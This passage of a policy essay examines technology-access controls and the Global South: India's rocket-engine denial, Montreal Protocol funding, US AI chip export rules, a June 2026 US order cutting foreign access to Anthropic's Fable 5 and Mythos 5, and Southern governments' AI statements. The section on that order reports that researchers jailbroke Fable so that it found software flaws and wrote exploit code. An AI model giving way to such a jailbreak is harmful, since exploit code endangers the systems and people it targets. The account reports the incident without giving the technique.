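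The United States persuaded Russia to suspend its rocket-engine contract with India by giving it a $400 million space-station contract and permission to launch nine commercial satellites. Russia had inherited the Indian contract and badly needed money. It suspended the contract in October 1993, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). Under a revised deal, India could buy seven finished stages but not the technology. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists claimed to have obtained the drawings anyway.

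Even if India had the drawings, they did not help it much. India first flew its own cryogenic engine successfully in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia suspended the contract. It had hoped to launch the new rocket by 1996. In the meantime it paid foreign companies to launch its two-tonne communications satellites.

American pressure caused only part of this delay. India set up a small cryogenics team in 1971 but closed the project three years later. In the 1970s a French company offered to transfer its engine technology for 10 million rupees, and India declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another rocket. When India asked again in the 1980s, the price was a thousand times higher. The imported stages were also unreliable. Only two of the six launches that had used them by 2014 succeeded, although Indian parts caused two of the four failures. Even by India's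 own estimate of 15 years, a project started afresh in 1993 would not have finished until about 2008.

The denial still set India back years, and it is hard to see how it made the world safer. India could join the missile regime only in 2016, after it had built most of what the regime once tried to keep from it. In principle, members get no special treatment when they buy from one another, but the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that American export rules do distinguish members from outsiders.

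### A ban that came with money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. The first version of the protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but made only vague promises of help.

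China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Officials in Delhi feared having to buy the replacement chemicals from the same Northern companies that had caused the problem, and critics called this "green imperialism". *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains that the two countries had a strong bargaining position. A ban without them would have failed, because growing use of CFCs in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world production from its 1986 level even if all four countries kept to the protocol's timetable.

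The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told rich countries to sell the technology for replacing ozone-destroying chemicals or change their patent laws. At a meeting in London that June, governments agreed to create a fund of up to $240 million for the first three years and promised to transfer the technology on fair terms. *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that China and India then said they would join. Pfluger thinks the threat of trade sanctions also influenced their decision.

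UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* sets out the Montreal Protocol's rules for poorer countries. A developing country qualifies for them if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. The article also states that these countries' ability to comply will depend on whether rich ones provide money and technology. If the help falls short, a country can report that it is unable to comply, and the other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent provision. A non-nuclear member that thinks the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise to disarm can complain or leave the treaty, but it cannot suspend inspections of its own facilities.

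The Multilateral Fund has since approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the protocol's technical advisers. The money covers the costs of switching, such as new equipment, patents and training. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010, and the world has now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

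Governments found their promise of technology harder to keep than their promise of money, because private companies held the patents. In 1997 Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol* complained that Indian companies could not get a licence to make HFC-134a, a common replacement for CFCs. Without a licence, they could not apply for money to convert their factories.

The money was also shared unequally. Chinese companies have received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth. This made sense for protecting the ozone layer, since China made and used so much of the chemicals, but it also meant that the countries able to do the most damage got the most help.

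Rich countries have recently become less generous. In 2026 the fund's members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, but only $360 million of that is new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million. Before the meeting, allAfrica reported that technical advisers had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the new budget will cover between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need.

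### How far the comparison with AI holds

The proposed rules for AI combine several kinds of control, each with a different precedent. Limits on chip sales resemble the supercomputer and rocket cases, because the supplier's government decides who may buy. The testing rules that Amodei proposes are less like the Non-Proliferation Treaty than his critics suggest. The treaty requires inspections in countries without the bomb but not of the five recognised nuclear powers' arsenals, whereas Amodei would start by inspecting the leading developers. His plan also has no cut-off date like the treaty's 1967 limit for nuclear powers. A new company could build a frontier model if it could get enough chips and passed the tests.

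Trained AI models are much easier to copy than anything in these older cases. Even with drawings, Indian engineers would have needed alloys, test stands and years of practice to build a rocket engine. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Controls on models may therefore fail faster than controls on engines did, which weakens the claim that they will keep frontier AI in the North. But a government that fears copying may impose broader restrictions, such as limiting downloads or remote use for everyone, because it cannot recall a model after release.

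Private companies also matter more in AI than they did in nuclear weapons, which governments built for themselves. Companies that want customers can push for access, as Cray did when it lobbied to sell to India, but companies can also obstruct it. If a treaty promised African hospitals the use of frontier models, American companies would have to provide the models, and the dispute over HFC-134a suggests that a promise between governments may not be enough to make them do so.

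A country would probably lose more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, and a refrigerator works without CFCs. AI's dangerous and useful abilities are harder to separate, because a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Replacing lost access could also require far more money than earlier compensation did. The Multilateral Fund has approved $4.38 billion in about 35 years, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single share sale. Rich countries might not pay for an AI fund large enough to make up for lost access, particularly since they have just cut the ozone budget.

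Checking compliance would be harder too. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium, and scientists can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air. Large data centres are visible, but it is hard to tell from outside whether one is training a dangerous model or doing ordinary work. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. Inspectors would probably need access to companies' computers and staff, and a government that distrusted Washington would want some of the inspectors to be its own.

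The greatest difference between earlier controls and controls on AI may be whether a country has time to develop a replacement. India spent two decades on its engine, which was still useful when it was finished. If AI improves as fast as Amodei expects, the technology a country lost would be obsolete even if replacing it took only five years, much as the Bangalore Cray was out of date before India gave up on it.

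### Why countries accept some controls

Countries that accept limits on themselves usually want limits on the powerful as well. The ozone agreement required rich countries to give up the same chemicals ten years before poor countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised disarmament but did not enforce it, and this is still the main grievance of countries that otherwise support the treaty. Amodei's testing plan meets the demand for limits on the powerful fairly well because it would bind American companies first, but his chip controls meet it badly because the United States would restrict other countries' supply and keep its own.

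Guaranteed access matters as much, and the guarantee has to hold even if the supplier's government changes its mind. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries a right to peaceful technology but leaves each supplier to decide what to sell. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is stronger because it lets developing countries cite inadequate help when they cannot comply. An AI agreement could copy this by linking a country's duties to the access it receives. For example, a government that lost access to frontier models or chips could stop enforcing the limits on its own developers until the other members had reviewed the case. Suspending those limits would worry people who fear unsafe models, so the limits on the most dangerous systems might have to stay in force.

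Countries outside a control regime also need a way to join that doesn't depend on defiance. A developing country could qualify for help under the ozone agreement by keeping its use of ozone-depleting chemicals below a published limit. India got its nuclear waiver and its place in the missile regime largely because it had become too capable to ignore. Amodei's coalition would admit countries that meet its standards. This is closer to the ozone model, provided the standards are public and a country such as Kenya could afford to meet them.

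None of the earlier agreements had all of these features in full. Most developing countries joined the nuclear treaty on unequal terms because they wanted their neighbours not to get nuclear weapons, and a country that is seriously afraid of AI might accept unequal terms for a similar reason. It would have less chance of improving them than China and India had in 1990, because they could have ruined the ozone agreement by staying out, and few developing countries could do that to an agreement on frontier AI.

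## When Washington cut off access to AI chips and models

India waited two years for an answer about the Cray supercomputer meant for Bangalore. In June 2026, Indian companies lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models within hours of the American government sending Anthropic a letter. One of them, Fable 5, became available again worldwide 19 days later. Washington also acted in January 2025 and November 2026 to limit which countries could buy AI chips. Officials justified these measures by citing hackers, weapons and China rather than human extinction.

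### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy advanced chips without a licence. More than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused one. All other countries had a quota on the chips they could buy.

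India was in the middle tier, along with most of Africa and Latin America. Switzerland and Israel were in it too, so wealth alone did not put a country in the top tier. A few poor countries fared worse. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Nicaragua among the embargoed states.

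The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until it had used up its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. The basic allocation was 50,000 advanced processors per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, and a government that reached an agreement with Washington could double it. Small orders did not count towards the allocation. A company in the middle tier could also apply for approval as a trusted data-centre operator. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the limit for such a company at 320,000 processors over two years, on top of the country's allocation.

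These limits would have rationed AI development without stopping it. Suppose India had put its whole basic quota into one cluster of H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Each chip would perform about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so training a model at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's law would take:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

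No country would use its quota like this, because companies and universities also need chips to run models. But 50,000 chips could have supplied the 9.3 million processor-hours that India's public programme had allocated by July 2026 in only eight days. The quota would have mattered mainly to large commercial data centres and to any company trying to keep up with American rivals, which faced no limit on the chips they installed at home.

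The rule also favoured American companies abroad. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a single approval would have let a trusted American company build data centres in most of the world. The company would have had to keep at least half of its advanced chips in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

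Similar restrictions applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not to open-weight models. American and allied companies could run the closed models in middle-tier countries, but a local company that applied to receive the weights faced a presumption of refusal, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A hospital in São Paulo could have used a frontier model in an American-owned data centre, but a Brazilian cloud company probably could not have hosted it.

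Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". No American official has come closer to stating that keeping frontier AI in Northern countries is a policy. Sullivan was talking about where companies train models, and in the same sentence he promised to spread American AI around the world. His statement is strong evidence of what the Biden administration wanted, but weak evidence of why Amodei or Altman warn of extinction.

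The quotas never applied, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". But the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, which may be why Saxena and Singh wrote in June that India already faced its quotas. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the order removing the text states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

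### What governs chips now

The November 2026 rule replaced the worldwide tiers with narrower controls. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). India is not on either list, so an Indian university can buy H100s without an American licence.

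Another part of the rule applies everywhere, including India. A supplier needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide computing equivalent to about 750 H100s or more to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The rule also covers companies from the Congo and Haiti, although few are likely to rent that much.

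American-owned companies in the five added countries don't need a licence as long as the supplier reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In Brazil, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep receiving chips for their clouds while Brazilian competitors apply to Washington case by case. ABES, a Brazilian software association with about 2,000 members, said the rule could create unequal competition and was also worried about universities and research centres, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

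Brazil's government set up a task force under two ministers but played down the rule, pointing out that it requires authorisation for sales and does not ban them. Washington added Brazil because data centres there are growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services in the country. It has not accused Brazil of deliberately sending chips to China.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, was also conciliatory. "We will comply," he said, while his government held talks with Washington. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the rule could, in the worst case, lower Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that data centres lose six months of operation and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

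In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects the rule to hurt anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects. He says companies that rent from an American cloud provider will notice it less. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. But he notes that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia, so the problem American officials are trying to address is real.

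The exemption for American companies has a plausible security reason, since Washington can supervise Microsoft more easily than a data-centre operator in Jakarta. But it puts local companies at a disadvantage in their own markets and makes renting AI from the United States easier than building it at home. This is better evidence than anything in the compute thresholds for the claim that the rules, in effect, confine frontier AI to Northern countries and firms. How much harm the exemption does will depend on how quickly officials grant licences, and neither ABES nor the Brazilian government has estimated that harm.

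The rule also looks odd beside American policy towards China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of H200-class chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A Brazilian university therefore now needs the same kind of approval for these chips as a buyer in China, the main target of the controls.

### The order of 12 June

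Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable has the stronger safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using such models to defend computer systems. Selected partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. India joined Glasswing only weeks before the June order, according to *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026). Indian officials and companies had already been asking Anthropic for wider access.

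On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built Anthropic's models into their own software, so a request could come from a foreign employee of an American company. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

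The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got round its safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Some early coverage, such as Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), had linked the order to a different jailbreak posted on X.

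Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, who could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

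Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company thought that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would block nearly all new frontier models.

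The administration may also have wanted to discipline Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But in the same month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so official concern extended beyond Anthropic.

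Anthropic lost customers everywhere and publicly disputed the government's evidence, which counts against the idea that Washington and the leading companies were working together to keep foreigners out. The episode is much stronger evidence that developers abroad can lose access to a frontier model overnight, regardless of what the company that made it wants.

### How access came back

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic then announced that it had restored access to both models, but it did not list the countries where Glasswing partners had regained Mythos.

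In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

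Fable became slightly more restrictive for all users, whether in Nairobi or Chicago. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

No foreign government was a party to these terms, though they cover models that people in other countries will want to use. A future cut-off might not need a formal order, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a request. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

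The June order treated users in Germany and Japan, two of Washington's closest allies, the same as users in India, and some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch". The Diffusion Rule would have put Germany and Japan in its top tier. The June order distinguished only between the United States and everyone else, which fits a fear of American control better than a theory about North and South. Rich countries can respond more easily, though, because they have more money to spend on alternatives.

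### Reactions in India

The order disrupted Indian developers, cybersecurity companies and other businesses that had begun building on the two models, according to Das and Aryan. Neehar Pathare, who runs the cybersecurity company 63SATS, said Indian banks and financial start-ups had been designing automated security tests around them. Without the models, he said, fixing a flaw would again take weeks instead of hours.

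Fable had been out for only three days, however, so few businesses can have depended on it. Pankit Desai, of the security company Sequretek, thought that losing Fable would hardly matter and that losing Mythos was the real setback. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had just agreed to give 50,000 employees access to Claude, but Anthropic's other models still worked. The main loss for Indian companies was confidence in their plans. A longer ban, or one that covered all of Anthropic's models, would have been far more damaging.

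An unnamed senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The official expected the disruption to Indian users to be temporary and thought the lasting damage would be to American companies' revenues. The official may be right about revenues if foreign customers start to see American models as unreliable, but even a temporary disruption was a problem for a security team that needed Mythos that week.

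Indian technology executives were more alarmed. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho wrote that "Globalization is dead" and urged the government to get Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, both Indian and Chinese. His post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), described the models as disabled for everyone outside America. The order was aimed only at foreigners, but Americans had lost access too.

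Pratyush Kumar, the chief executive of Sarvam AI, warned users not to confuse access with ownership. He wanted more countries to be able to run and improve AI systems "within their own perimeters". Aakrit Vaish, who founded an Indian AI investment company, had often asked what would happen if the United States cut off access, but had not expected it to happen so soon. He called sovereign AI "the largest business opportunity of our times". Kumar sells sovereign AI and Vaish invests in start-ups, so both could profit from the alarm, but the order showed that the risk they described was real.

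Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys executive, wanted India to have a fund of 500 billion rupees a year for AI and other advanced technology. Each year's funding would be nearly five times the entire five-year budget the government had approved for its IndiaAI Mission. Hemant Mohapatra, whose investment firm has stakes in both Sarvam and Anthropic, replied that talent and access to processors were scarcer in India than money. He estimated that training a trillion-parameter model from scratch would cost $500–600 million, including about $250 million for computing.

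As Mohapatra's answer suggests, a country that pursues sovereign AI by training its own model still needs chips, and the best ones are subject to American export controls. Etisha Garg, who works for the coding company Cline, expected more developers to turn instead to open-source models, which Washington cannot switch off once someone has downloaded them.

Samir Saran, president of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, pointed out that the order controlled people rather than chips or code. "Focus on capability, not access," he wrote. He suggested that India use its data as leverage in negotiations, since American companies that want the data also have something to lose.

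### The power that Anthropic had asked for

About two days before the order, Amodei had published his June essay, which proposed giving government the power to block models that failed tests for dangers such as cyberattack. A critic could say that Anthropic got what it had asked for and objected only because its own product was the first one blocked.

The company replied that it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order fell well short of that. The letter gave no specific evidence, and before the launch the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a way to defeat them broadly. An official who had to justify the decision publicly would have struggled to explain why code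 that weaker models could also write made Fable too dangerous.

A better process would have reduced the risk of a mistaken ban, but foreign users could still lose Fable just as suddenly if it failed a fair test. A new law would not automatically remove the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June. To protect people abroad, Congress would also have to limit those powers, which Amodei's proposal for fair testing does not do by itself.

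A safety test would also differ from the June order because a block under Amodei's plan would apply to Americans too. If a model is too dangerous to release, they should not have it either. An order based on nationality leaves a dangerous model available to American criminals while taking it away from hospitals in Accra. Anthropic turned the June order into something closer to a general recall only because it could not tell its users apart by nationality. If it learns to do so reliably, the government could cut off foreigners next time without inconveniencing American voters, and would have less reason to hesitate.

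## What governments of the South have said and signed

Governments have more reason than columnists to be careful about accusing Anthropic of a plot, because a foreign minister may need chips or a trade deal from Washington the following week. They may therefore suspect more than they say in official texts. Most of what Southern governments have said about frontier AI since 2023 makes at least one of four points: the safety rules are a plot to exclude them, they want a seat where others write the rules, they want access to the technology, or they want limits on the companies that build it. The charge of a plot is the intent version of the confinement claim. A demand for a seat or for access can express the effect version, but a government with no suspicions might make the same demand.

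The number of developing countries that have endorsed a text depends on whether the count includes China, Singapore, Türkiye, the Gulf monarchies and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", Computer Weekly reported. They were especially worried about computer security and biotechnology. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed, as did China. Britain chose the guests, so the signatures don't show how many other developing countries would have agreed.

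The full membership of the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States drafted the first, adopted in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China drafted the second, adopted in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one. Both passed without a vote, so there is no list of supporters and opponents, but no government that distrusted the American text insisted on a vote.

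The summits moved away from catastrophic risk. In Seoul in May 2024, governments still agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier models, and Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* lists Chile, India and Indonesia among them. France and India jointly chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, where signatories of the final statement promised to narrow inequalities and help developing countries. The signatories listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) include at least 12 developing countries on the narrow count. The United States refused to sign, and its vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

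India called its own summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit, and the change in emphasis extended to the declaration. The full text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", but uses "voluntary" ten times. A short passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the rest is about access. Governments took note of three non-binding initiatives: a charter for spreading basic AI resources more widely, a collection of successful applications for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

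India's technology minister first announced that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 89 countries, 36 are developing countries on the narrow count and 45 on the wide one. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not among the 89. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that it required little of its supporters.

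The New Delhi declaration counts against the view that Northern governments use these summits to impose safety rules on the South. India ran the meeting and produced a text with no rules for frontier AI, and the United States accepted it after rejecting the Paris text. India may have dropped the language of risk partly to win the American signature, in which case the pressure was against guardrails.

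Some Southern critics of the technology industry are angry about this. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026) traces a decline from Bletchley, where governments discussed their own duty to test models, to New Delhi, where they trusted companies to act voluntarily. The essay describes the outcome as a deal between India and large American technology companies, and compares it with the $100 billion of private investment that France attracted around its summit. It gives no terms for an Indian deal, and offers a simpler explanation, that no host wants a diplomatic failure. But it complains that American companies face too few rules, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that they want rules to shut others out.

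### Who writes the standards

In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which gave many governments their first chance to object. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

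The safety session dealt mainly with how to make national rules compatible. Orembo thinks this left out the question of what safety means, and reports comments from three Southern participants. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African wanted frameworks that reflected conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

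The Costa Rican point explains why suspicion is hard to dispel. A government without the computers or specialists to test a frontier model can check neither a warning that the model is dangerous nor an assurance that it is safe, so it has to decide whom to trust. More computing power and trained staff would help it check both, so this demand for access has a safety purpose.

Pakistan's remark comes closest to the effect version, since standards written by a few can easily suit those few. But the delegate objected to who writes the standards, and someone who fully believed the extinction-risk warnings could make the same objection. Orembo wants Africa to have its own testing institute and may have picked remarks that support her case, though she also reports that most Southern governments argued about power and capacity.

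Activists were much harsher than any of the delegates Orembo mentions. On the day the session opened, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reported that two coalitions had denounced an AI order they said lacked legitimacy. The coalitions said that people in the South supply the labour, minerals, land and energy for AI but have no say in how it develops.

### What BRICS leaders signed

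The clearest official version of the worry about effects is in a statement on AI that BRICS leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They said that technical standards must not become trade barriers for smaller economies, according to *A Seat at the Table* (TechAfrica News, 2025). An expensive testing requirement could become such a barrier even if nobody planned it. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the leaders also wanted open-source AI, shared technology, and the UN in charge of global governance. In the official text, they accept that governance should reduce risks, provided that it respects sovereignty and represents all countries.

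Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said more bluntly in Rio that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Lula was attacking the concentration of ownership, but he did not say that the owners had invented AI's dangers to protect their position.

When BRICS leaders met again in New Delhi in September 2026, they committed themselves to carrying out the Rio statement. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes them as saying that international cooperation should make AI resources more accessible "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". They also wanted a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". In the passages Mint quotes, the leaders demand access but don't accuse anyone.

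That restraint is only weak evidence about how the leaders saw Amodei's plan. They adopted the declaration on the day he published his September essay, so their negotiators had probably settled the wording before reading it. But the leaders had known for three months about the June cut-off of Fable 5, and for years about American chip controls.

*BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) deplores attempts to undermine global institutions by deliberately withholding money owed to them, which sounds like a criticism of the United States, although the text names no country. It also lists protectionism among the world's problems and asks for more developing-country officials in senior UN posts. BRICS members could have complained about AI safety rules in the same indirect language. But some, such as the United Arab Emirates, which has reasons to stay on good terms with American chip suppliers, might have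 resisted, and a text that needs every member's consent tends to lose its strongest criticisms.

### South Africa backs Amodei and asks for more

The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* describes the summit as a contrast between a West worried about extinction and other countries more interested in getting hold of AI. That fits the declaration fairly well, but not what South Africa's president said. In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* the next day, Cyril Ramaphosa told the other leaders that they should listen carefully to the people building the most powerful systems, and he repeated their warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He also agreed with Amodei, by name, that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government authority, as aviation and nuclear power already do.

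Ramaphosa wanted BRICS to create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Companies would have to report serious incidents and apply stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. At the same time, developing countries would receive investment in their own AI capacity. *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* identifies this investment as the main difference from most frontier safety proposals, because it would give the countries accepting oversight some means to build the technology too.

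Ramaphosa adopted Amodei's testing plan without the parts that trouble the South most. He did not ask for chip controls against China, a fellow BRICS member. In the same speech he supported Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS AI ecosystem, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*. His praise for Amodei in front of Xi strongly suggests that he does not see the safety warnings as a Northern trick.

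The proposed mechanism would have trouble getting access to American models. Evaluators need close contact with a company's systems and staff, and Washington is unlikely to allow that for a body that includes China, Russia and Iran. It could test any model with public weights, which would include many Chinese models but not Claude or ChatGPT. Ramaphosa would probably need a broader organisation, and eight days later he joined a call to explore one.

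South Africa is also badly placed to lead. Its government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April after the reference list turned out to contain fabricated academic citations, so it was proposing international oversight without a national policy of its own. In July, Ramaphosa had urged Africans to adopt AI services "at scale" and warned that hesitation would leave them behind. Those remarks are compatible with wanting oversight, but they suggest that the summer's alarming incidents, or Amodei's essay itself, changed his emphasis.

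### India wants a say but no pause

India's technology ministry has not called the warnings a plot either. It sees no reason to pause while India is behind the frontier, but its officials did not dismiss the dangers, according to Kumari. They said companies must already report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and that the government was tightening the rules on how quickly they report and what they disclose. The government is also planning an AI safety institute.

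On this view, a slowdown is a sensible thing for other countries to discuss. The view leaves open whether India would accept limits if one of its own companies reached the frontier, or support a treaty that bound only the current leaders in AI.

India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, was more concerned with influence. In New York in late September, he warned that AI must not create new divides and urged developing countries to use the forums they already have so that others do not "deprioritise" their concerns. He suggested that they share AI tools and frameworks developed in their own countries. According to Outlook India, he also complained that international organisations that should have provided solutions had become another problem. That view may make India slower to support a new global AI body, although Jaishankar did not make that connection.

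India's position has changed since 2023. At Bletchley that year, it signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, but the text it produced as summit host in 2026 does not contain the word "risk". Its ministers now talk more about who benefits from AI and who governs it. This is consistent with India wanting frontier AI and seeing little to gain from discussing how to restrain it. However, any host trying to get both the United States and China to sign would also have had to leave a lot out.

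### The September debate at the United Nations

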